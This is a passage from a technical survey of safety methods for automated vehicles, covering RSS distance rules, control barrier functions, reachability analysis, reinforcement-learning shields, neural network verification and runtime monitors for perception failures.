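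Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap drops below $d_{\min}$. The rear car must then make a "proper response", in which it may accelerate at no more than $a$ for the response time and must then brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. When a situation becomes dangerous, the gap still equals the safe distance, which is just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The car then either returns to a safe gap or stops without contact, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated this proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and translated the model into Python in steps that preserve the proof.

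### What the proof promises

The theorem guarantees that the ego vehicle will not run into the back of the car in front if that car brakes no harder than $B$ and does not reverse. RSS adds similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. If every road user followed all the rules, there would be no collisions. But real drivers do not always follow them, and a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash.

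The cut-in can still end in a crash for which the ego vehicle is not to blame under RSS. Suppose the other car enters 20 m ahead. Under RSS, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. These cars were already less than 72 m apart lengthwise while in separate lanes, so the sideways movement created the danger, and the driver who moved has the duty to stop it. The ego vehicle must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. But if the other driver now brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle has 45 m to stop. Even with equally strong brakes it needs about 52 m, so it hits the other car.

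The guarantee also depends on values that somebody has to choose. The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than $B$, but raising $B$ without limit amounts to assuming that every car ahead can stop instantly, which would require a gap of 97 m here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and they accept that the values should differ on wet or icy roads. The distance rule takes the measured positions and speeds as correct, so sensor errors need a separate argument, which relies on redundant sensing systems.

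### Control barrier functions

RSS does nothing until the gap is too small. A control barrier function restrains the planner earlier and more gradually. It is a function $h$ of the vehicle's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, take theirs for cruise control from a rule of thumb, "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. In metres and seconds this gives $h = D - 1.8\,v$, where $D$ is the gap and $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed. In its simplest form, the filter's condition is

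$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\gamma h$$

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of itself per second. A margin that shrinks this way never falls below $h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which is always positive, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the cut-in, $dh/dt$ is the speed of the front car minus the speed of the ego vehicle, minus 1.8 times the ego vehicle's acceleration $u$. The condition becomes

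$$u\ \le\ \frac{v_f - v + \gamma h}{1.8}$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.5 per second. At a gap of 60 m, $h$ is 15 and the limit is $(-5+7.5)/1.8$, so the car may accelerate at up to about 1.4 m/s². At 50 m, $h$ is 5 and the limit is $(-5+2.5)/1.8$, so the car must brake at about 1.4 m/s² or harder. A larger $\gamma$ postpones the intervention. With $\gamma=1$, the car could hold its speed at 50 m but would have to brake harder later.

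The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's own:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{planner}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program, because the objective is a square and the constraint is linear in $u$. Computers solve small ones quickly, and Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this type have run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on walking robots and scale-model cars. When acceleration is the only command, no solver is needed. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) gives a closed-form solution for this case. Here the solution is the smaller of the planner's acceleration and the limit. At 60 m, a request for 2 m/s² is reduced to 1.4 m/s², and a request for 1 m/s² goes through unchanged.

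$h$ must be chosen so that acceleration appears in the condition, because acceleration is what the filter adjusts. If $h$ were the gap minus 10 m, for example, its rate of change would depend only on the two speeds, and the filter would have nothing to adjust.

### When the brakes are too weak

The quadratic program above allows any braking force. If the ego vehicle, still at 25 m/s, is 45 m from a stationary queue, the margin $h$ is exactly zero, which counts as safe. To keep $h$ from becoming negative, the car must brake at $25/1.8$, or about 13.9 m/s², which is beyond the brakes and tyres of ordinary cars. With a limit of 6 m/s², it needs 52 m to stop, so it will hit the queue. A program that includes the brake limit has no solution at this point. The safe set is wrong because it includes states with no safe action left.

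Ames and colleagues repair this by building the brake limits into the barrier. Their new function is

$$h_F = D-\max_t\big[s(t)-s_f(t)+1.8\,v(t)\big]$$

where $s$ and $s_f$ are the distances the two cars travel if both brake at their limits from now on. With limits of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car in front, the cut-in now requires a gap of about 60 m instead of 45 m. At 60 m the old filter allowed the car to accelerate. The new one demands gentle braking of about 0.8 m/s², and if the front car brakes at its limit, it demands 4 m/s², which is all the ego vehicle has. It assumes an immediate reaction, however, where RSS allows half a second.

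In their simulation of a car that catches up with slower traffic, the first filter exceeded the comfort limit of a quarter of gravitational acceleration. The second started braking earlier and stayed within the limit. Ice changes the limit, and *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barriers that adjust to limits that vary over time. But the adjustment still requires knowing how slippery the road is. Ames and colleagues also left open how to construct such functions for vehicles in general and how to combine the barrier for following with the one for lane keeping, since two constraints that can each be satisfied alone may still conflict. RSS avoids this conflict on roads with a shared lane layout because each nearby car imposes its own upper limit on acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all.

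Control barrier functions work well when the hazard is simple. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter on a deliberately undertrained driving policy that, without it, averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions with road boundaries in four simulated scenarios. The filter prevented all of these collisions. This is an easier test than traffic, however, because road boundaries do not move.

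### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes where vehicles can get to, given limits on what they can do. The set-based version works forwards in time. If the other car in the cut-in travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², it will be between 16 and 21 m further on after one second, and between 24 and 44 m after two. The planner treats the whole interval as occupied. Because the interval grows from 5 m to 20 m between the first and second seconds, a planner that had to avoid it for long would soon run out of room. Planners therefore commonly check only a short stretch of the plan, together with an emergency stop at its end. If both stay clear of everywhere others can reach, the car carries out the stretch. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop from the last plan that passed.

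Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the crash. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition*, describe its result, the backward reachable set, as the states from which a system may become unsafe despite its best efforts. The method assigns each state a value

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{ego}}\ \min_{\text{others}}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(x_t)$$

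where $\ell$ is the clearance to the nearest obstacle and is negative in a collision. $V$ is thus the smallest clearance that will ever occur if the ego vehicle drives as well as it can and everyone else does the worst they can. For a car that approaches a stationary queue with brakes of 8 m/s², $V$ is the gap minus $v^2/16$, so at 25 m/s every gap below 39 m is already lost. A filter can leave the planner alone until $V$ gets close to zero and then apply the best evasive action, which the calculation also supplies. Nobody has to guess a barrier function, and the brake limits are part of the problem from the start.

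The drawback is the amount of computation. In most cases $V$ has no simple formula, so a computer solves a differential equation for it on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a problem with two variables, such as a gap and a speed, needs 10,000 points. Two cars, each described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed, need $10^{16}$. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the practical limit at six variables. Chen and colleagues split some systems into smaller ones and recombined the results without loss of accuracy, which let them handle a six-variable drone. Traffic with several road users has far more variables. The guarantee is also limited to disturbances within the assumed bounds, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) makes clear.

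### Learned barriers and how to certify them

A neural network can replace the grid and handle many more variables. Engineers train it to approximate $V$ or to act as a barrier function. But the network has errors, and if it overestimates $V$ near the edge of the safe set, the filter intervenes too late. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains networks towards subsolutions, which are functions that never exceed the true value. Every state that a true subsolution marks as safe is safe, but it also marks some safe states as unsafe.

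The tests simulated aircraft and drones, but no cars, with up to 13 variables. Without a filter, 8.5% to 26.5% of starts ended in a collision, depending on the setting. *ConDR* had the lowest collision rate of the methods compared, with no collisions in some settings, without intervening more often.

To certify a learned barrier, engineers have to show that it is negative in every collision state and that, wherever it is zero or positive, some available command satisfies the decay condition. Random sampling cannot show this. If 1,000 random states all pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of states fail, but the failures may all lie in the narrow band near the edge of the safe set, where the filter intervenes. A verification program divides the state space into small boxes and computes bounds on the network's output that hold throughout each box. If the bounds show that both conditions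 hold in every box, the proof is complete. If the program finds a state that fails, engineers add it to the training data and retrain the network. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the grid does, so using a network moves the computing problem from finding the barrier to proving it correct. The proof also covers only a mathematical model of the vehicle, and the real vehicle may have worse tyres than the model assumes.

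### Shields for reinforcement learning

The constrained training methods described earlier exceed their cost limits while the policy is still learning. A shield can prevent unsafe actions during training as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes placing the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it overwrites the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

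To build a shield, engineers describe the world as a finite set of states and treat safety as a game against the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. For example, suppose a car moves up to three whole cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step each time. At speed 3, it needs three free cells to stop behind a parked lorry, because it moves two cells in the step when it slows to speed 2 and one in the step when it slows to speed 1. If there are five free cells, holding speed 3 would leave only two, so the shield blocks that action even though the car is still more than a step away from hitting the lorry.

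A shield that treats the environment as an opponent can be very restrictive, so some shields instead allow an action if the probability of eventual harm stays below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates such shields automatically for small grid worlds with slippery floors or a pursuer. The calculation is done once, before training, and needs a model of the environment with all its probabilities, which are known for a grid world but not for a city street. Dividing real positions and speeds into cells also brings back the problem of too many states.

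### Collisions avoided and progress lost

*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports the most informative recent test, which measured both safety and progress. It adds layers around a learned planner, SparseDriveV2, and runs the combined system in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a set of ordinary routes and matching versions with unusual hazards. A rule-based checker scores each proposed path for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress, and rejects paths that score below a threshold. The results below are averages over both kinds of route.

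| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | 0 |
| With rule-based checking | 0.095 | 60.0% | – |
| Also with improved detection | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| Also with recovery planning | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |
| All layers, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% | 26.2 |

Checking alone removed almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car's only alternative to a rejected path was a cautious fallback. Better detection improved both results, though the system still called for recovery once every 18 m on average. Recovery planning lets a vision-language model pick a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, which the checker must then approve. More routes succeeded than with the cautious fallback, but collisions nearly tripled. The manoeuvres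 also made the ride rougher in a second simulator, and choosing one takes seconds, which is too slow for an emergency.

The same researchers tried an RSS braking layer on the same planner. The share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%, while a combined driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5. These results are weak evidence about RSS because the layer could brake only when its proposal also scored better than the planner's under a separate formula, a condition that is not part of RSS as its inventors define it.

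*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) shows why collision counts should be reported with distance driven. The paper tests a method that refines a learned planner's paths before the car follows them. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The rate fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, because the car also drove further. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the geometric overlap check raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance, which is good evidence that the check prevents crashes. Removing the reward for progress cut collisions to two, but the car also drove much less.

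Sometimes a filter has little visible effect. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* also tested its clearance check on a conventional planner in 50 simulated scenarios. Collision results did not change and progress fell slightly, though in one scene the clearance to a pedestrian grew from 0.73 m to 1.12 m. The paper's conformal guarantee did not cover these runs because the check had no calibrated margin.

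### Obstacles the filter does not see

A filter's calculations depend on the perception system's estimates. If the ego vehicle overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the cut-in, it calculates the RSS distance as 67 m instead of 72 m. Engineers can cover errors of this size with an extra margin, for instance one from conformal prediction. But if the perception system misses a car entirely, the filter has no constraint for that car and will allow a plan that would hit it.

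Bansal and colleagues respond by giving the filter its own obstacle detector, a classical lidar algorithm without a neural network. Its geometry means it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx+b$. With invented values of $k=0.01$ and $b=0.2$ m, it is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 m high from 50 m away. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 50 m from speeds up to about 24 m/s, which becomes its highest provably safe speed.

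To test the design in CARLA, the researchers made the learned driver ignore an obstacle in its lane, and it crashed in every run. With the lidar layer there were no crashes, but no car completed its route, partly because the experiment ended each run when the car came to a full stop. The guarantee assumes working sensors. It covers stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away from the ego vehicle, but the researchers describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

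### Over-caution and unsafe fallbacks

The original lidar layer treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path. When Bansal and colleagues put the missed obstacle beside the lane, the car stopped for it in the run they illustrate. They then let the layer use the learned driver's lane detection, so that it only eased off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, and the car finished the route. Safety engineers normally forbid a checked component to rely on an unchecked one, but Bansal and colleagues prove that their original guarantee still holds if the unchecked information comes from a module with no connection to the obstacle detector in either direction. The guarantee still does not cover faults in lane detection.

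Excessive caution is also easy to overlook in safety statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving system Autoware had no collisions in 108 cut-in tests and passed, but the assessors rated its behaviour as ultra-conservative in 98 of them. The tests covered a whole driving system rather than a filter, but a table of collisions would not show this caution in a filter either.

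A standard barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each instant, even if a slightly larger one now would prevent several later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections, which cut the average amount of intervention by about half across 100 collision-avoidance cases. The barrier condition stays in place, so under the method's assumptions a bad estimate can make the filter less efficient but not less safe.

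All these methods need a safe fallback, and most researchers use braking, which may be the wrong choice for a car in traffic. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes to a standstill in front of a human driver. In scenarios preselected for the study, the car behind hit it in up to 86% of cases when the driver took 2.5 s to react. Halving the deceleration reduced this to 37%, or 19% with a reaction time of 2 s. Even gentler braking would protect the driver behind, but the remotely driven car might then hit whatever is in front. Under RSS, the drivers who followed too closely would be to blame for the rear-end crashes. A developer who wants fewer injuries still has to count those crashes, and choose between hard braking, gentle braking and pulling over based on the surrounding traffic, including the vehicles behind.

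## Verifying and monitoring the neural networks

A safety filter can react only to obstacles that the perception system reports, and most automated vehicles use neural networks for perception. Engineers can try to prove in advance that a network gives no harmful output for any input in a given set. They can also run a monitor alongside the network that signals when its output is probably wrong. A proof needs a mathematically stated requirement, which usually doesn't exist for perception. A monitor can work without one, but the monitors with published error rates tend to miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

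### Proving a bound on a network's output

Verifying a network $f$ means showing that every input in a set $X$ gives an output in a permitted set $Y$:

$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

If the claim is false, a good verification program returns a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. Testing can also find counterexamples but cannot rule them out, because $X$ normally contains too many inputs to try.

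In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A network with two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad a,b\in[0,1]$$

Suppose $y$ is a steering command that must not exceed 1.5. The quickest way to bound $y$ is interval arithmetic. The sum $2a-b$ lies between −1 and 2, so the first neuron outputs between 0 and 2. The second neuron also outputs between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies in $[-2,2]$. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. No input reaches the upper bound of 2, because the largest first output needs $a=1$ and the smallest second output needs $a=0$.

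Splitting on the sign of the first neuron removes the contradiction. If $2a-b$ is positive or zero, then $y=(2a-b)-(a+b)=a-2b$, which is at most 1. If it is negative, then $y=-(a+b)$, which is at most 0. The requirement $y\le 1$ therefore holds in both cases. The split also improves the lower bound. In the first case $a\ge b/2$, so $a-2b\ge-1.5b\ge-1.5$. In the second case $a$ is below 0.5, so $-(a+b)$ is above −1.5. The true range is $[-1.5,1]$. The second neuron needs no split because $a+b$ is never negative.

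Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Verification research is largely about avoiding most of these splits.

### From Reluplex to current tools

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the first convincing demonstration of neural network verification on a realistic system. They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a neuron temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs the violation later, and splits on a neuron only after repeated repairs. Splitting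 on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

For 42 of the networks, the researchers proved that an intruder directly ahead never leads to the advice "clear of conflict". Checking another property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The method also found a fault, an input for which one network's output differed from the lookup table's. A further property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement. All these results concern single pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids collisions.

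Current tools mostly use bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For the first neuron in the example, $z=2a-b$ runs from −1 to 2, and over that range

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1]$$

Substituting the upper line gives $y\le(a-5b+2)/3\le1$, and substituting the lower line with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives $y\ge-1.5b\ge-1.5$. These bounds are exact, and no split was needed. With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ the lower bound would have been −2, so the tools search for good slopes. In large networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, so the tool splits on a neuron, recomputes the bounds in each half, discards any half that passes and continues with the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound.

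An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams took part the following year and that α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation tool that runs on graphics processors, came first. Three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner's results on other networks were more mixed.

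| Network | Question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | Is the turn advice correct? | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Can small pixel changes alter the class? | 18 of 18 |
| Reduced YOLO object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | Does it still find the object? | 66 of 72 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | Can small pixel changes alter the class? | 123 of 200 |
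| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Can small pixel changes alter the class? | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel, so most neurons keep a fixed sign. The traffic sign results are more relevant to driving. The classifiers recognised between 82% and 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool could prove any of the 45 robustness properties.

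Verification programs also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong, ranging from one by the winner to 955 by an early prototype. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, far more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. Since ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, its result needs independent confirmation. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

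### Certified robustness

The image questions in the table are about robustness. A network is robust at an image $x$ if every image $x'$ close to it gets the same label:

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x')=\text{label}(x)$$

The condition on the left allows every pixel value to change by up to $\varepsilon$. Researchers summarise a network by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it robust.

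Training a network to be easy to certify reduces its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With $\varepsilon=2/255$, where 255 is the full brightness range, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, a network of the same design had ordinary and certified accuracies of 57.2% and 35.5%, respectively. A wider network at the smaller $\varepsilon$ classified slightly more images correctly, 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was 60.3%, and the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14% of its images.

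These proofs are useful against deliberate attacks that alter pixels slightly, but most hazards on the road change an image much more. Fog, a low sun or a pedestrian turning sideways alters thousands of pixels by large amounts. One of the competition's benchmarks, for an indoor robot, covers camera movement instead, but only shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 25 m/s travels in less than a millionth of a second. A network can also be provably robust at an image it misclassifies. If it classifies a cyclist as a bush, the proof shows that it will do the same for slightly altered versions of that image.

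### Why perception resists specification

In ACAS Xu, "close and directly ahead" is defined by ranges for five numbers. A camera image contains millions of numbers, and nobody can write the conditions that separate all images with a pedestrian from all images without one, because those conditions would amount to a perfect pedestrian detector. *Generate and Verify* (2020) calls it impossible to specify such properties formally.

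The paper gets around this by training a decoder, a network that draws an image from a few meaningful numbers, such as an object's position. Engineers then verify the decoder and the perception network together, checking that for every position in a range, the estimated position is close to the one that produced the image. The competition has a benchmark of this kind for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, with only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variation in the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. But real taxiways vary in more than two ways, and the proof covers only images that the image-generating network can draw. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to road driving, with requirements such as steering right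 whenever the image shows a right turn.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second, separately trained network in place of the missing definition. For example, if the second network recognises a stop sign, the driving network must slow down. The researchers recommend training the second network on different data, because if both networks overlook a faded sign, the requirement still counts as met. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) covers an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues attached a learned recogniser of input properties near the network's output, and relied on assumptions in the verification because the whole network could have millions of neurons. The proof in each of these methods depends on the accuracy of the learned component that defines what is being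 verified.

### Closed-loop verification

Safety depends on the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which can often tolerate an isolated perception error. Closed-loop verification therefore replaces the perception network with a simple statistical model of its errors and analyses how the vehicle moves. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) builds one such model from recorded data for each environment condition. A proof rule then bounds the probability of failure however the conditions change during a trip. The case studies are an aircraft on a taxiway and a simulated model racing car.

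As an invented example, suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames by day and 30% at night, and the car brakes too late after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of braking too late is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000, by day and $0.3^3$, or about 1 in 37, at night. Under that assumption, the probability for any mixture of light and dark is at most the night figure. But a pedestrian in a dark coat is just as hard to see in the next frame, so the misses may not be independent. If they always came in runs of three or more, the night figure would be close to 30%. A model that leaves out this dependence can therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. Even a perfect model of the recorded data does not cover conditions missing from that data.

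### Signs of failure that a monitor can use

While the car is driving, a monitor has no correct answers to compare with, so it has to infer failure from indirect signs. One is an unfamiliar input. A simple detector measures how far the network's internal activity is from the nearest training examples. Others accumulate evidence over time, as in the CUSUM method:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

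Here $e_t$ is the monitored quantity, such as a prediction error, and $f$ and $g$ are its distributions in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an average delay of 8.2 steps with $g$ known and 12.4 steps with $g$ unknown, with a stable false-alarm rate. If a step lasts 0.1 s, a car at 25 m/s travels about 31 m in 12.4 steps.

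Unfamiliar inputs are not always the dangerous ones, however. An object detector may correctly detect a bright pink lorry unlike anything in its training data, yet miss a half-hidden child on an ordinary street. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the data flow, and the model's response time and outputs.

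A camera network may also be wrong when its output disagrees with another source, such as when lidar detects an obstacle where the network reports an empty road. The other source can also be a second model. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal features of an object detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They convert both into vectors and train the system so that a large angle between them indicates that the detector has missed a person. Like the three-sensor design described earlier, these comparisons can't detect a mistake that both sources make.

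A network's own uncertainty would be the easiest warning sign to use. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of its detections with a score of 0.9 are real. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no detection to score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested confidence as a warning of missed objects and found it worse than guessing. They suggest this is because scenes with missed objects tend to be crowded, so the highest score in the scene also tends to be high.

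### Missed failures and false alarms

TRIM monitors a lidar object detector. It summarises the activity in the detector's early layers with five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes the statistics from four successive frames to a small network that estimates the probability of a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 150 recorded drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 m, in a corridor extending 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side. Failures occurred in 15% of frames. The table below gives their false-alarm rates, and its last two columns apply those rates to 1,000 frames, of which about 153 contain a failure.

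| Share of failures caught | False-alarm rate | Failures caught per 1,000 frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 50% | 122 | 425 |
| 90% | 64% | 137 | 544 |
| 95% | 76% | 145 | 643 |

The frames are half a second apart, so at the 80% setting the car would receive more than one alarm per second, too many to brake for each one, and almost four in five would be false. Using four frames instead of one raised the probability that the monitor ranks a random failure above a random good frame only from 0.686 to 0.704, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers present TRIM as a supervisory signal that needs little computation and do not claim that it can assure safety alone.

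Zimmermann and colleagues report a better result on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their monitor rejects images it classifies as unsafe, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The detector did not improve, so the benefit depends on how many images the monitor rejects and what the car does when it rejects one. The advantage also shrank in rain, snow and fog, where the share found was 71.4%, against 68.3% for a simple nearest-neighbour monitor.

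*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports the most favourable results. Its monitor, FAME, caught 29 of 31 silent failures in difficult scenarios and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The paper puts the true false-alarm rate at no more than 3.6% of scenarios, but this applies to ordinary scenes, where false alarms are easiest to avoid. TRIM's two rates come from the same drives, so they are a better guide to what a car would experience.

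The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. A false alarm that only saves a recording for engineers to label does almost no harm. If each alarm slows the car slightly, more than one false alarm per second is too many, and a system that triggers emergency braking would need a far lower rate than any of these monitors has shown.

### Performance by situation

Instead of judging single frames, engineers can estimate how well a component works in each kind of situation and restrict the ODD accordingly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD by conditions such as weather and time of day and count successes and failures separately. For $r$ people found and $s$ missed, the estimated detection rate is

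$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

which is the same correction for small counts as in the three-sensor example. They applied this to a camera-based detector and a large set of American road images.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

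The problem in fog barely affects the overall figure because fog is so rare in the data. Even if 5% of the people appeared in fog and the rest on clear days, the average would fall only from 65% to 63%. With 22 observations, the estimate for fog is uncertain, but its entire 95% confidence interval, from about 8% to 45%, is well below 65%. The calculation treats the 22 people as independent, though, and if they came from only a few images, the true uncertainty would be larger.

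The method also depends on identifying the situation correctly. If the car's software mislabelled 22 people seen on clear days as seen in fog, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 44%. Herd and colleagues tested such errors and found they most distort the estimates for rare situations, where separate estimates are most needed. Dividing the situations more finely makes the problem worse. For example, the test data contained only one lorry on foggy nights, and the detector missed it.

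### Limits for end-to-end models

Models that turn images and text into driving actions are much harder to verify than any network in the competition. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and process 32 × 32 pixel images, and the winner still left 77 of 200 questions open. A driving model may have billions of parameters and take input from several cameras. It may also produce its answer word by word, with each word affecting the next, so a proof would have to cover every possible sentence. There is also no formula for the right action in an arbitrary street scene.

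In a design such as UniAD, engineers can check some intermediate outputs by comparing the detections and the predicted map with lidar data or a stored map. But the planner may use internal features that do not appear in these outputs, so correct detections do not show that the plan took the detected objects into account. The planned path is easier to check, because a safety filter can test it regardless of what produced it. If a single network turns camera images directly into control commands, engineers can check only the final command.

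When a model states its reasoning, engineers can also compare that reasoning with its planned path. If the model outputs "slowing for the car entering from the right" with planned speeds of 25, 24 and 22 m/s, the two agree. If the speeds are 25, 25 and 26 m/s, a simple program can flag the contradiction. When the two agree, engineers can test whether the stated reason caused the braking by removing the other car from the image, or replacing the sentence, and checking whether the plan changes. If the plan stays the same with a new sentence, the text did not influence it. Neither the comparison nor these tests can catch a cyclist that the model failed to detect, because neither the sentence nor the plan will account for the cyclist.

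Most of the additions that developers described in 2025 and 2026 are conventional components placed around the driving model, such as the separate planner of a dual-system design, the rule-based checker in *AutoAgent0* and the lidar detector in *Synergistic Simplex*. The competition's new specification format, released in 2026, can describe several networks in one question, so verifiers could in principle analyse a planner together with a learned checker. None of this makes the driving model itself easier to verify, and developers who argue that such a model is safe have to rely mainly on the surrounding checks and on its performance in simulation and traffic.

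## How many miles it takes to show that crashes are rare

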